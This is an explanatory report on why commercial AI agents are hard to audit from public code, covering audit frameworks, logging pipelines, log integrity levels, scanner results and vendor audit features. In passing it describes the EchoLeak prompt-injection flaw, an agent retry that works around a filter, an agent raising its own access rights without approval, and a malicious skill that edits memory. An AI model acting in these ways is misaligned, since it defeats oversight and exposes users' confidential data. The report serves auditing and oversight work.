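# Why commercial AI agent deployments are hard to audit from public code

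## What an audit of a deployed agent requires

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools, such as looking up a record, sending a message or changing a database entry. Companies run agents in sales, customer support and office work, often on another company's product. To audit an agent is to examine, after the fact, what it did, whether it broke a rule and who was responsible. Outsiders can learn something about agents from public code, meaning source code and configuration that anyone can read, but it lacks most of the information an audit needs.

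*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) opens with an example in which a company's agent reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on behalf of an employee. A day later, the recipient complains that the email revealed confidential information. The company has to establish what happened, whether the agent complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. Nian, Yuan and colleagues argue that with most agent systems in use today, nobody could answer those questions with confidence.

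### Accountability, auditability, auditing and observability

In this framework, the goal is accountability, which means that an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and assign responsibility for a violation. A system is auditable if it produces, keeps and exposes enough trustworthy evidence to make this possible. Auditing is the work of reconstructing events from that evidence. It starts when a complaint arrives, after the agent has run, so the agent must already have left the necessary evidence.

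Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, take a more demanding definition of accountability from political theory. An actor is accountable when it must answer to a forum that can question it, judge it and require a correction. On that definition, a company could reconstruct every detail of the email and still not be accountable to the recipient if the recipient could not challenge the result. A log can serve as evidence before such a forum but cannot replace it.

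Observability is a more modest property that lets an operator see what a running system is doing, usually through dashboards and traces (a trace is a step-by-step record of one agent run). A trace can contain everything a developer needs for debugging and still be useless for investigating the complaint. Shi and DiFranzo point out that a tool history may show that a message was sent, but not which request authorised the recipient, which policy permitted the message or whether it contained private data. They examined 63 public papers and documents about agents and found clear descriptions of traces or monitoring in 37. Only 6 clearly described a checkpoint before a consequential action, and one described a way for an affected person to contest the outcome. One person did the primary coding, and Shi and DiFranzo limit the finding to what is publicly visible, so it can't be used to estimate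 how many companies have such controls but don't disclose them.

### The verdict and its five conditions

A defensible audit, according to Nian and colleagues, ends in a verdict with five slots:

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here s is the action under audit, c is its context, and ν is the finding, comply or violate, under a stated policy. The responsible party, or chain of parties, is r, and σ is the guarantee that protects the supporting record against alteration. For the email, a full verdict might read: "The agent sent this text to this address at 15:40, on its second attempt, after a filter had blocked the first. This violated the rule on customer data. Responsibility runs from the mail tool through the agent to the employee who set the task. A signed log supports these findings."

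*Action recoverability* requires the record to contain the actions that matter to policy, in enough detail to reconstruct them. The authors measure presence and detail separately. Action coverage is the share of policy-relevant steps that appear in the record. Record fidelity is the average share of necessary fields that survive for those recorded steps. Suppose the email run had five relevant steps and the log has entries for four. Coverage is then 0.8. If each entry should hold five fields (caller, tool, arguments, result, time) but holds only the tool and the time, fidelity is 0.4. A log that listed only the name of every tool call would score 1 on coverage, but the auditor still could not find out what the email contained.

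*Lifecycle coverage* adds the context of retries, fallbacks, approvals and handoffs between agents. An auditor who sees only the customer query and the final send cannot tell a clean run from a retry that worked around the filter. The paper again uses two measures, the share of phases recorded and the amount of activity in the missing phases, because a record with nine of ten phases may be missing one step or a thousand. The paper acknowledges that its measure does not by itself distinguish an approval phase that never took place from one that took place but left no entry. Explicit markers at the start and end of each phase might be needed to tell them apart.

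The finding depends on *policy checkability*, which means that the record holds the fields needed to apply a rule mechanically. The framework covers only structural rules, such as "this tool requires prior user approval". A rule against disclosing anything that could identify a customer depends on the meaning of the text, and the paper leaves checking such rules as an open problem. This limit matters for the email because the complaint is about disclosure. An auditor may be able to prove that nobody approved the message but have no mechanical way to prove that one of its sentences identified a customer.

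*Responsibility attribution* requires a record of the whole chain behind an action, from the person who made the request, through the agent, any second agent and the tool, to the outside service. If a log names only the program that sent an email, an auditor can identify what carried out the action but not who could answer for the decision. Tracing who caused an outcome across several agents reportedly remains a largely unsolved problem.

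The other four conditions depend on the last one, *evidence integrity*, because an auditor cannot rely on even a detailed record if someone may have edited it without being detected.

Nian and colleagues checked eleven earlier works on agent safety, monitoring and auditing against this list. None covered all five conditions, and integrity and lifecycle coverage were the most neglected. The list follows from the form of the verdict, and Nian and colleagues offer no formal proof that it is complete. Shi and DiFranzo's standard includes repair and contestation, which the verdict does not. Under Nian and colleagues' framework, a deployment counts as auditable only relative to a set of rules and minimum scores, but they give no guidance on how high those scores should be.

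### Why one missing field can defeat an audit

To apply the rule "customer data may be emailed only after approval", an auditor needs to know whether an email was sent, whether it contained customer data, and whether someone approved it beforehand. If the company provides a log of 10,000 events that records the time, tool name, arguments and output of each event but has no field for approval, the auditor can identify the emails and their contents but can't tell whether they were approved.

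Nian and colleagues state the general result as a proposition. If a field that a rule requires is absent from every entry that could bear on the rule, the rule returns ⊥, meaning "undecidable from the record", instead of "comply" or "violate". This follows because deciding the rule requires the relevant entries, taken together, to preserve every required field. They concede that this is "not a deep result", but it means that a larger log is not necessarily easier to audit. A rule that is undecidable from 10,000 events is still undecidable from ten million if none of them records the missing field.

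*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, explains why cleverer analysis does not help. It considers two possible histories of the email. In one, the employee reads the draft and approves it before it is sent. In the other, nobody looks at it. The log cannot record the approval, so its 10,000 entries are identical in both. Any method that reads only those entries must return the same answer for both histories. "Comply" would be wrong for the second and "violate" would be wrong for the first, so the only sound answer is "undecidable".

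The proposition is somewhat stricter than the rule. An email without any customer data satisfies the rule whether or not anyone approved it, so an auditor could clear those messages from the existing log. Only the emails that did carry customer data are undecidable, presumably including the disputed one. Undecidability also depends on which record the auditor checks. If the company keeps approvals in a separate ticketing system, that system may settle the matter. An auditor who reports a violation merely because the log shows no approval overlooks the possibility that someone gave approval without it being logged. Zhao gives the example of an authorisation log that a company lost when it moved its storage. The auditor should report the loss as a record-keeping failure, but it does not prove that the agent broke the rule.

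Software that checks records automatically may report a violation when the record lacks the information needed to decide. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) tested a method in which one model condenses each agent run into a short ledger and later checks apply policies to that ledger. In a set of simulated customer-service tasks, the customer could also operate tools, and the ledgers often recorded an action without recording who took it. That omission caused most of the false alarms on a policy about phone roaming. In those cases, the checks should have returned "undecidable". A model that read the full record raised no false alarms on the same runs.

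Permission fields seem to be scarce in practice. In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) surveyed 90 studies and found that logging methods commonly keep inputs, outputs and execution context, but far fewer keep the permissions that governed an action. They explain that inputs and outputs are easy to capture as they pass through the software, whereas someone has to deliberately attach a permission to an action. These are research methods, so the finding does not show what companies log.

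An approval field is also only as reliable as whatever fills it in. Zhao describes a case in which the agent's own chat interface logged a confirmation for an email with an attachment under a user's account. The firm's policy required a grant issued by a separate authorisation server. A signed-in person had to approve the grant in advance, and it had to name the recipient and the attachment. The server's log was complete and contained no such grant, so the email violated the policy. Even a proper grant would not show what the person understood when approving it.

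In the same example, if the firm claims that a person approves every such email, an auditor can refute the claim with one authenticated exception. Supporting the claim is much harder, because the auditor must match every email to an approval and show that no email is missing from the records.

### Four levels of integrity

Nian and colleagues grade the protection of a record on four levels:

- **None (level 0).** Anyone with write access can change an entry without detection.
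- **Append-only (level 1).** The system accepts new entries and prevents deletion or reordering, but no cryptography binds the individual entries.
- **Hash-chained (level 2).** Each entry carries a hash of the one before it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes when the data change, so an edit to one entry breaks the links after it.
- **Signed (level 3).** The system adds digital signatures to entries or batches, and a third party can verify them without relying on the original system.

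Even at the top level, a signature authenticates only the entries that someone submitted and cannot reveal a missing one. In another of Zhao's constructed examples, a signed and hash-chained agent log passes verification and lists three external emails, but the company's mail gateway shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the account. The auditor cannot tell which without another record. Verification also cannot rule out that the company rebuilt the entire chain, unless an independent party holds an earlier checkpoint.

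Late repairs also have limits. If the company signs its log on the day of the complaint, the signature protects the log from that day onward but does not prove that nobody edited it before then. The company also cannot recover an approval that left no trace. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) addresses the five conditions and describes a system that issues a certificate for each action at the moment of decision, so the audit does not depend only on evidence assembled afterwards.

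### Who holds the evidence

*Trustworthy agents*, by Claude developer Anthropic, describes an agent's behaviour as the product of four layers: the model, the harness, the tools and the environment. The harness is the software around the model. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) also counts as part of the harness the operational configuration through which a model receives context, uses tools and produces effects outside itself. An audit also has to cover the people involved and the permissions they gave. The table divides a deployment, meaning one agent as an organisation runs it, into seven parts. The vendor is the company that supplies the model, the agent product or the platform, and the deployer is the organisation that uses the agent.

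| Part | What it can settle about the email | Usual holder |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Which version wrote the text | Vendor; also the public, if the developer has released the model |
| Harness | What the model received and which tool calls ran | Vendor or deployer; the public for a minority of products |
| Tools | What the mail and database connections could do | Vendor, deployer or third party; manuals are often public |
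| Settings | Whether an approval step was switched on | Deployer, often inside the vendor's platform |
| Permissions | Which records and addresses the agent could reach, and who allowed it | Deployer and its individual users |
| Run records | What the agent did that day | Split between vendor, deployer and third parties such as a mail provider |
| Staff procedures | Who was supposed to review the draft, and how | Deployer |

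Public code can supply the harness and sometimes the tools, but even that is uncommon for commercial products. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents and found that 23 were fully closed, while the other 7 published their framework or harness. It describes business agents as joint products of the platform and its customer, neither of whom fully sees the other's contribution. With HubSpot's Breeze agents, for example, the customer fills in prompt templates and decides whether actions need approval. Approval is on by default, but an agent that starts automatically can run in the background without it. If Breeze had sent the disputed email, the existence of an approval step would have depended on one customer's configuration, which no public repository contains. An auditor would also need a run record to establish what the agent did, because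 the configuration only shows what it could do.

The Index marks a field "None found" when its authors found no public information and "None" when they confirmed that a feature was absent. An outside auditor needs both labels and will use "None found" far more often.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) examines EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a malicious email with hidden instructions extract confidential data. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. Ezell and colleagues could infer from the public advisories that the harness had failed to filter the incoming instructions and the outgoing data. They could not determine whether the model had failed to recognise the instructions as hostile or had recognised them and complied anyway. To determine that, and to judge whether the fix was adequate, an investigator would need the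 activity logs, the model's reasoning traces and the change history of Copilot's defences. In other incidents, users hold some of the evidence, because they know which accounts and permissions they gave the agent.

Nian and colleagues did not test their framework on a commercial deployment. All their evidence comes from open-source projects, which they list as a limitation. They scanned six such projects and ran trials of their own logging and recovery tools. They write that auditability arguably matters most in commercial deployments. These systems may have internal audit infrastructure that public code does not show. They may also face obstacles that the study did not measure, such as vendor lock-in, where leaving a supplier is so hard that the customer has little leverage, and trust boundaries, where control of keys, rules and records passes from one organisation to another.

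An outsider who reads only public code cannot tell what records the company in the email case keeps. The company might keep a signed log with a separately issued approval for every message, in which case the gaps in public agent code would not reflect its records. It might equally have only a debugging trace on a vendor's server, under retention rules that it does not control.

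## What public agent code shows about commercial agents

Public repositories are the easiest place for outsiders to look for evidence about agents. Nian and colleagues base part of their case on a scan of six open-source agent projects that produced 617 security findings. The result applies to the agents that companies run only if the findings are genuine, if agents with security flaws also tend to have poor audit records, and if closed agents resemble open ones. All three assumptions are doubtful. The third is the hardest to establish, because even a perfect reading of public code would not show how closed agents differ from open ones.

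### The scan of six open-source projects

Agent Audit, the scanner behind the result, performs static analysis, examining a program's text without running it. *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes 57 rules that it applies to Python code and configuration files. The scanner's main technique is to trace untrusted data through a function. It marks any value that enters the function from outside, such as a user's request or the model's output, and reports a finding if that value reaches a dangerous operation, such as running a system command. Other rules search for passwords left in files and for settings that give an agent's tools wider access than they need.

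The scanner gives each finding a confidence score. A finding in a function that the model can call as a tool starts at 0.90, and one in ordinary code starts at 0.55. If the code cleans the untrusted value before using it, the scanner multiplies the score by 0.20. A tool finding would then drop to 0.18, and the scanner suppresses findings below 0.30 as likely false alarms. If the mail tool in the email example inserted the model's text directly into a system command, the scanner should flag it with high confidence.

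The six projects were OpenHands and SWE-agent, which carry out software tasks; Gorilla, which trains models to call programming interfaces; CodeAct, whose agents act by writing code; MLAgentBench, a benchmark of machine-learning experiments; and Generative Agents, a simulation of human behaviour. Of the 617 findings, the scanner rated 269 (44%) as critical. About 64% fell under "tool misuse", where a tool function accepts input from the model without checking it. The severity rating describes how much damage a flaw could do if it is real. The scanner separately rates confidence that the flaw is real, and only 134 findings (22%) reached the highest confidence tier.

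Agent Audit's developers, Zhang and colleagues, assembled 22 code samples with 42 known vulnerabilities to test the scanner. It found 40 of them, with 6 false alarms, while two general-purpose scanners, Semgrep and Bandit, found 10 and 11. Agent Audit did much worse in an outside test by Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), who describe in *AgentLens* how they ran it on two other open-source agents and checked the findings by hand. In Langflow, a tool for building agents, they confirmed none of the findings, some of which were dummy keys in test files that the scanner had reported as exposed credentials. In Aider, a coding agent, they confirmed three findings and found many false positives.

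Lv and colleagues were promoting a rival tool, and neither agent was among the six in the original scan, so the false-positive rate for the 617 findings is still unknown. But Nian and colleagues report a similar problem themselves. When a later version of the scanner examined OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, it produced 680 raw findings and classified 615 of them (90.4%) as likely false positives, mostly because OpenClaw deliberately gives its extensions wide privileges. Of the remaining 65 findings, 31 were confirmed and 34 still needed manual review. OpenClaw is unusual in this respect, so the 617 findings shouldn't be discounted by the same 90%, but the raw count is still a poor estimate of the number of real flaws.

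The scanner also misses flaws. It follows data only within single functions, so it loses track of values passed between functions, and it searches JavaScript and TypeScript only for simple patterns. Public agent code does contain exploitable flaws, and Lv and colleagues confirmed 11 in Langflow and 8 in Aider with their own tool. That tool looks for a route from an attacker-controlled input to a dangerous operation, then runs the agent to see whether the attack works.

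Their results also show that suspicious code is a weak predictor of exploitable code. Across five open-source coding agents, they used static analysis to flag 535 potentially weak components, derived 70 attack routes and confirmed 44 vulnerabilities. Goose had about ten times as many flagged components as Roo-Code (303 to 31) but only two more confirmed vulnerabilities (12 to 10).

### Whether security flaws imply missing evidence

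Nian and colleagues call the scan a "lower bound" on the auditability gap because they reason that auditability requires security. A system that does not check the inputs to its tools cannot produce trustworthy records of its actions, and if its agents do not authenticate one another, no one can reliably attribute responsibility for those actions. If public projects fail at basic security, they probably also fail at the harder task of keeping audit evidence.

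The scan would give a lower bound, a figure that the true value cannot fall below, only if every finding were real and every real flaw left the audit record incomplete or untrustworthy. The second condition fails even in simple cases. Suppose the company's mail tool does insert unchecked text into a system command. Despite this serious flaw, a separate mail gateway could still record every message with its sender, text, time and approval, so an auditor could reach a verdict on the disputed email. The scan could also miss an agent that is hard to audit, because an agent might pass all 57 rules and keep no records.

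The argument works better for flaws that let an attacker run code on the machine where the log is stored, because the attacker could then rewrite the log. The OpenClaw scan found a related case, in which a skill (a package of instructions that a user can add) included an instruction to modify a memory file that influences the agent's behaviour in later sessions. A malicious skill could change the agent's behaviour in the same way without anyone noticing. To identify such cases, an auditor has to know where the records are and who can write to them, which a tally of findings by security category does not show.

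Nian and colleagues acknowledge that these are "security measurements, not direct auditability metrics". They list as an open problem whether static analysis of code could predict which of the five conditions a system will fail. They suggest that a scanner for this would look for different things, and in the email example might flag a mail tool with no structured logging, a customer query with nowhere to attach an approval, or a skill with no signature or fixed version. A count of those gaps would be much better evidence about auditability than the 617 findings.

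The choice of projects weakens the inference further. Most of the six are academic research projects, and nobody needs to establish who authorised an action in a simulation of human behaviour. The clearest exception is OpenHands, one of eleven coding harnesses whose source code Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) studied in *Harness Engineering*. In the July 2026 version, OpenHands appends every event in a run to a persistent log, writes each event to its own file, removes secrets and can replay the run. The developers had recently restructured the project, so the scan may have covered an older design. A scan for security flaws also does not detect good logging.

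### What readable code leaves open

Even if an auditor could read all the code of the agent that sent the disputed email, the code would not show whether approval was switched on that afternoon.

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, shows how much can depend on settings. Cowork, a feature of Anthropic's desktop app, runs its sessions on Claude Code. By default, a session on the user's machine follows the policy the user's company has installed on that device. Claude Code never applies settings from the company's web console to a Cowork session, even if the user signs in with a business account. If the company requires sessions to run in a full virtual machine, the device's policy files are not present in that machine. An auditor with the full source code and the company's written policy would therefore still need to find out where the session ran.

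Code is also weak evidence of what a particular run logged. A logging statement produces an entry only if the run reaches it and the deployment has that level of logging switched on. Researchers can count the statements themselves quite accurately. Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?*, searched for them in public repositories using patterns that had 96% precision and 94% recall in a manual check. They found that coding agents changed logging statements less often than human programmers did in 58.4% of the repositories. This finding concerns logging in the software that agents write for other people. An agent that writes code with few logging statements may still leave a full audit record of its own work.

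Retention and access are similarly hard to audit from public code. The OpenHands code shows that the harness writes one file per event, but the deployer decides how long to keep those files and who may edit or delete them. If an administrator deleted one last month, the source code would look the same. Nian and colleagues make the general point that before deployment, an inspector can examine code and configuration but cannot certify what happens in an actual run or what its record contains.

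The auditor also needs the version that ran on the day in question, and harnesses change quickly. Barbaste and colleagues examined eight systems in April 2026 and again in July, by which time three of their earlier observations were outdated enough to need substantial revision. They also found that developers were moving behavioural rules out of prompts and into configuration. Where the deployer controls that configuration, the public code increasingly shows which options exist but not which ones the company chose.

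### Claude Code's exposed source

An accidental leak in March 2026 made it possible to see what outsiders can learn from a closed product's code. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reported that a routine update to Claude Code included a debugging file that pointed to an archive of the product's full source. Fortune (2026) put the size at around 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files. Anthropic said that human error in packaging the release caused the leak, and that it exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. Developers copied the code across GitHub within hours.

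Barbaste and colleagues used the snapshot to analyse Claude Code alongside harnesses with published source. They could count its 43 tools and describe how its main loop handles them. Claude Code may run tools that only read information at the same time, but by default it treats a tool as unsafe to run alongside others, including the tools that edit files and run commands. These details would help an auditor interpret a log, for example to decide whether two actions recorded at nearly the same time could have interfered with each other.

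They also found that Claude Code's sandbox, which isolates the commands the agent runs, is optional. The source therefore shows that a company could have used a sandbox, but not whether it did. Similarly, the source includes a permission system but not the permissions any customer granted.

The accidentally exposed code gave outsiders a much better understanding of the product's design, but no evidence about any customer's run. It was a harness, so it did not include the model or whatever Anthropic's servers record about each request. By July 2026, Anthropic was distributing version 2.1.206, which Barbaste and colleagues warn may differ from the March snapshot they read. An auditor investigating an incident in July would have had to establish whether the relevant code had changed.

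Google, by contrast, has moved from open code to closed. It developed Gemini CLI, another coding agent, under an open-source licence, but in May 2026 it announced a closed-source successor, Antigravity CLI. In June it ended Gemini CLI service for consumers, though enterprise customers kept access. An open harness covered by a survey can therefore be replaced by a closed one within months.

### How companies build their agents

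Public code would be more informative if companies built their agents mainly from public parts. The best evidence on whether companies do this comes from Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*. They interviewed 20 teams, 14 with agents in production and 6 with pilot projects. They also surveyed 306 people who build agents and based their main results on the 86 whose systems were in production or pilot use.

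Of the 20 teams, 17 had built their own implementation and 17 used closed models, so at least 14 did both. Teams said they built their own software because they needed to connect the agent closely to proprietary systems, found the basic agent loop easy enough to write themselves, or worked under company rules that prohibited certain outside libraries. The three teams with open models chose them to save money on large workloads or to meet restrictions on sharing data.

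In the survey, by contrast, 61% of respondents with deployed agents used a framework, a library of ready-made code for building agents, and 25% used LangChain or LangGraph. The two results come from different samples, so they do not contradict each other. The interviewed teams may have been further along. Two teams had moved from a framework to their own code when preparing for production.

Even if the 61% figure is right, scanning a few popular frameworks would cover only a component that many commercial agents share. A company that uses LangChain still has to choose the tools, write the instructions, and decide on permissions and records, which are the parts an auditor most needs to see. Coding agents may not share even this component. Barbaste and colleagues found that none of the eleven harnesses they studied used a general-purpose agent framework at runtime.

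Pan and colleagues do not present their percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. They recruited teams through their own professional networks and referrals from those teams, and teams could take part only if company policy allowed it. The companies most secretive about their agents were probably the least likely to take part. They distributed the survey through Berkeley events, an online course and social media, which may attract people who experiment with public tools. The data also date from April to November 2025, which is old for this field. The results are good evidence that many teams build private systems on closed models, but weak evidence of the exact proportion.

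Many of these systems also retrieve confidential data (69% of those surveyed). A company handling such data has a stronger reason to keep records than a university group with a research prototype, but also a stronger reason not to publish them.

### What a small public share can establish

The sampling problem can be put in numbers. Let *s* be the share of all agents whose code is public, *p* the share of those public agents that pass some test of auditability, and *q* the share of closed agents that would pass it. The overall pass rate is:

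sp + (1 − s)q

Outsiders can measure *p* but not *q*, which could be anywhere from 0 to 1. The overall rate must therefore lie between *sp* and *sp* + (1 − *s*). If 10% of agents are public and 20% of those pass, the overall rate is between 2% (if every closed agent fails) and 92% (if every closed agent passes).

The range is always 1 − *s* wide, whatever the value of *p*. If better analysis showed that every public agent in this example failed, the range would shift down two percentage points, to 0–90%, but its width would not change. A larger or more careful scan of open projects therefore cannot narrow the range.

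The AI Agent Index, by Staufer and colleagues, classed 23 of its 30 products as fully closed. The other seven, which had an open framework or harness, included OpenAI's Codex, Gemini CLI and the automation platform n8n. In a hypothetical case where two of those seven passed, the overall pass rate could be anywhere from 2 in 30 (about 7%), if none of the closed products passed, to 25 in 30 (about 83%), if all of them did.

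Economists call this approach partial identification, and Charles Manski did much to develop it. The analyst first works out what can be concluded from the data without assuming anything about the missing cases, then adds assumptions one at a time so readers can see how much of the conclusion depends on each. The table shows both examples under several possible assumptions.

| Assumption about closed agents | 10% public, 20% of them pass | 7 of 30 open, 2 of them pass |
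|---|---|---|
| None | 2% to 92% | 7% to 83% |
| They pass at the same rate as open agents | 20% | 29% |
| They do no better than open agents | 2% to 20% | 7% to 29% |
| They do at least as well as open agents | 20% to 92% | 29% to 83% |
| Their pass rate is within 20 points of the open rate | 2% to 38% | 13% to 44% |

Assuming equal rates for public and private agents gives a single answer, but the assumption is hard to believe because it requires a company's decision to publish its code to be unrelated to how well it keeps records. A harness that outside developers can inspect and a private system built around a bank's existing controls have different users, budgets and obligations, any of which could affect the audit record.

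Treating the scan of six public projects as a verdict on commercial agents assumes that closed agents do no better. Nian and colleagues do not draw that conclusion. It is somewhat more plausible to assume that closed agents do at least as well when the companies running them handle confidential data. Those companies have a good reason to keep records, but they may not keep them, and even under this assumption most of the range remains possible. The 20-point limit is arbitrary because no study has measured the difference between open and closed agents.

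Direct access to closed products would narrow the range without any of these assumptions. If outside auditors examined ten of the 23 closed products in the Index and found four that passed, the range would shrink from 7%–83% to 20%–63%. Each closed product they examined would narrow it by 3.3 percentage points. If they chose the ten at random, they could also estimate the pass rate among the rest, with some sampling error. That estimate would be unreliable if companies had volunteered the ten products, because companies with good records have more reason to come forward.

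Even the widest ranges in the table may be too narrow. The Index covers prominent, general-purpose products that the public can obtain and excludes the internal and specialised systems that many of Pan and colleagues' interviewees had built, so the open share of all commercial agents is probably well below 7 in 30. The calculation also assumes that public code is enough to decide the test. That may be true of a test such as "the harness can record the arguments of every tool call". But an open harness does not show whether a company kept its approvals for a year. For that test, the effective value of *s* is zero and the range is 0% to 100%.

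### Public logs of agent runs

Run records are public for a small part of the commercial market. GitHub, the code-hosting company, lets developers assign tasks to an agent that works in a sandbox on GitHub's infrastructure. If the repository is public, so are the task and its log. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) collects these logs up to late September 2026. The dataset covers 635,886 sessions, or individual executions of the agent, in 40,565 repositories.

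These records give an auditor much more information than source code does. A session log contains the prompt, the agent's reasoning text and every tool call with its arguments and result, so a researcher can check whether an agent ran the tests before it submitted a change. AgentLogs also includes sessions that failed and sessions whose work the developers rejected. Richards and colleagues contrast it with SWE-chat, an earlier collection that favours successful work because it depends on developers installing a logging tool and publishing the results.

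The records still have gaps that would matter in an audit. The model's name is missing for 25.3% of sessions. The session record often omits the comment or instruction file that shaped the task, although the log may contain it. The dataset includes the history of each pull request (a proposed change that other developers can review) but does not link the events in that history to particular sessions. If an agent worked on the same pull request three times and a developer approved it once, the auditor would have to work out which version the developer had seen.

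Richards and colleagues keep a session in the dataset even when they could not find its log. Their published averages imply roughly 11,000 such sessions, just under 2% of the total. An auditor can therefore distinguish a session with a missing log from one that never took place. Richards and colleagues left out repositories that their owners had deleted, renamed or made private before the collection if GitHub no longer made them available, so an auditor cannot tell from the dataset that those repositories existed.

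The dataset also gives outsiders a limited way to check whether the logs have been altered. GitHub produces and stores the originals, so outsiders ordinarily have to trust that it has not changed them. By comparing the originals with the dataset's dated copy, they could detect changes made to these sessions after the copy was taken, but not before.

AgentLogs is a very narrow sample of commercial agents. It excludes private repositories and agents that developers run on their own machines. Only 2.18% of the popular public repositories that the researchers checked had used the service. GitHub's own Copilot agent accounted for 98.8% of the recorded workflow runs, so the dataset mostly describes one product doing one kind of work. It shows little about how companies record the actions of agents that email customers or change their account details.

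Companies hold much larger collections. According to Richards and colleagues, Microsoft researchers analysed logs of 13.5 million Copilot conversations from production use. They published only aggregate results, not the logs, prompts, tool inputs or the agent's output.

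## Audit systems inside companies that outsiders cannot see

Microsoft's researchers could study 13.5 million Copilot conversations because the company's systems had recorded them. A company that runs an agent can have many layers of auditing, from the harness that logs tool calls to the internal auditors who check the controls around them. Almost none of this is in a repository that outsiders can read.

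### One tool call through a logging pipeline

Suppose the agent in the email example calls its mail tool at 15:40. The pipeline described here combines common practices, and a real company may lack several of its stages.

The audit record starts in the harness, the code that runs the model's tool calls. When a model generates a call to the mail tool, a well-designed harness logs the recipient, subject and body before running the call, then adds the mail server's reply. If the harness logs nothing until the reply arrives, and the connection drops after the server has accepted the message, the log may have no entry for an email that the recipient received. The logging code usually belongs to the vendor or the deployer, so a scan of public repositories misses it. Even when the harness is open source, a company can replace its logging code with a private module.

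A filter then removes sensitive data before storage. It may replace a customer's name with a placeholder or delete the whole body of the email, which protects the customer but destroys evidence the complaint depends on. Using the same placeholder for a customer every time preserves more evidence, because an auditor can still see that the agent looked up a customer and then wrote about that same customer. Public code may include a redaction function, but the list of fields it removes is normally private configuration.

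The harness sends the filtered entry to a trace store. Many tracing tools follow OpenTelemetry, an open standard that records each operation as a "span" with a start time, a duration and a link to the operation that caused it. The spans of one run form a tree that leads from the employee's request to the mail call. Busy services often keep only a random sample of traces to save money. At a sampling rate of 10%, there would be a 90% chance that the store had no trace of the disputed email. The public tracing library lets a company set the rate, but the rate it chose is in a private settings file.

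Security teams often copy some events from the agent's trace to their own log, where they can compare them with sign-ins and network traffic. This helps auditors because different administrators control the copy, so an employee who can edit the trace may be unable to edit the security log. However, the forwarding rule, which is set in the security team's console, may pass on only the tool's name, the account and the time. Nobody can reliably match the two records unless both carry the same run identifier.

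Administrators also decide how long each store keeps its entries, usually following a written schedule. The trace, the security copy and the chat transcript may have different limits, so an investigation that starts eight months later might find the security entry but not the text of the email. Outsiders cannot tell from source code what these limits are, or whether the company's lawyers suspended deletion after the complaint.

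Someone still has to review the records. A procedure may require a supervisor to read fifty of the agent's emails each week, and the evidence that this happened is in tickets and sign-off sheets. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, published a hypothetical case in which an agent raises its own access rights for 30 minutes while tuning a system. The log entry reads "Permission temporarily elevated to complete task", but the reviewer has to check a different system to learn that there was no ticket or human approval.

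Finally, internal auditors test whether the procedure works. They might take 40 messages from the company's mail gateway and look for an approval for each. Sampling from the gateway is better than sampling from the agent's log, which may be missing some messages. The results normally go to management and the board's audit committee.

Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, classify auditors by their access. Internal teams typically have "white-box" access to a system's internals. Trusted third parties have "grey-box" access, so they can assess documents and run controlled tests. Outside researchers have "black-box" access, so they can only send inputs and observe outputs. They cannot tell from an agent's replies whether it logged the exchange. Vadlamani and colleagues add that outsiders often see real-world behaviour that does not appear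 in controlled testing, so internal access does not replace outside reports.

### What Microsoft, Salesforce and ServiceNow document

Vendors publish detailed manuals for parts of this pipeline. These manuals are the vendors' own accounts of what customers can record with their products, and they don't show what any particular customer recorded.

Microsoft's compliance service, Purview, holds the audit log for Copilot Studio, its tool for building business agents. Microsoft lists events for creating, deleting, publishing and sharing an agent, and for changing its authentication, components or plugins. Changing the agent's separate diagnostic logging should also create an event. Another event type records that a person used the agent.

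For each use of Copilot, Microsoft documents fields for the user, the time, the agent and model versions, and the plugins involved. The record also identifies the files and emails Copilot accessed, whether it read or changed them, and whether a policy blocked it. This is much more detailed than a list of tool names, but the record contains only identifiers for the prompt and response, not their text. Copilot Studio stores the text separately, and another Purview tool "attempts to retrieve" it. An auditor of the disputed email would need both records and permission to read each. None of the common fields Microsoft lists is for a person's approval of an action, so an auditor could not tell from those fields alone whether the rule about prior approval was followed.

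Customers could easily misunderstand this arrangement, because Microsoft states on another page that prompts and responses "are captured in the unified audit log", which sounds as if the log contains their text.

Microsoft also states that Copilot Studio does not log some of the channels people use to reach an agent, and that the audit feature does not cover customer accounts under FedRAMP, the US government's cloud security programme. Copilot Studio can record events only for users with a Microsoft 365 licence, which a member of the public who writes to a company's agent is unlikely to have through that company. Customers cannot stop the collection of administrative events, but they can disable the audit log in Purview and set the retention period for message text to zero days. In the tests described in Topedia's *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview* (2026), the log recorded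 administrative activity only for agents built in Copilot Studio.

Logs can also omit events that the vendor's documentation says they record. Datadog Security Labs, part of a company that sells monitoring software, reported in *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) that Copilot Studio failed to log some administrative changes that Microsoft had documented as logged, and that the problem partly returned after a fix. An auditor who finds no record of a settings change therefore cannot conclude that nobody made one.

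Salesforce's platform, Agentforce, can record more of an agent's intermediate steps. Salesforce's *Your Agents Are Getting More Capable. Is Your Observability Tooling Keeping Up?* describes session traces that capture the user's input, the planner's decisions, the flow of prompts and actions, errors and the final output. Agent Platform Tracing also shows how long each step took and where a chain of actions broke (Salesforce, 2026). Salesforce also describes an audit trail that holds the prompt, a version with personal details masked, and safety scores. Masking may not be active, however, since Salesforce's *Agentforce Privacy FAQ* (2025) says the company had disabled it for Agentforce to improve the agents' performance and accuracy.

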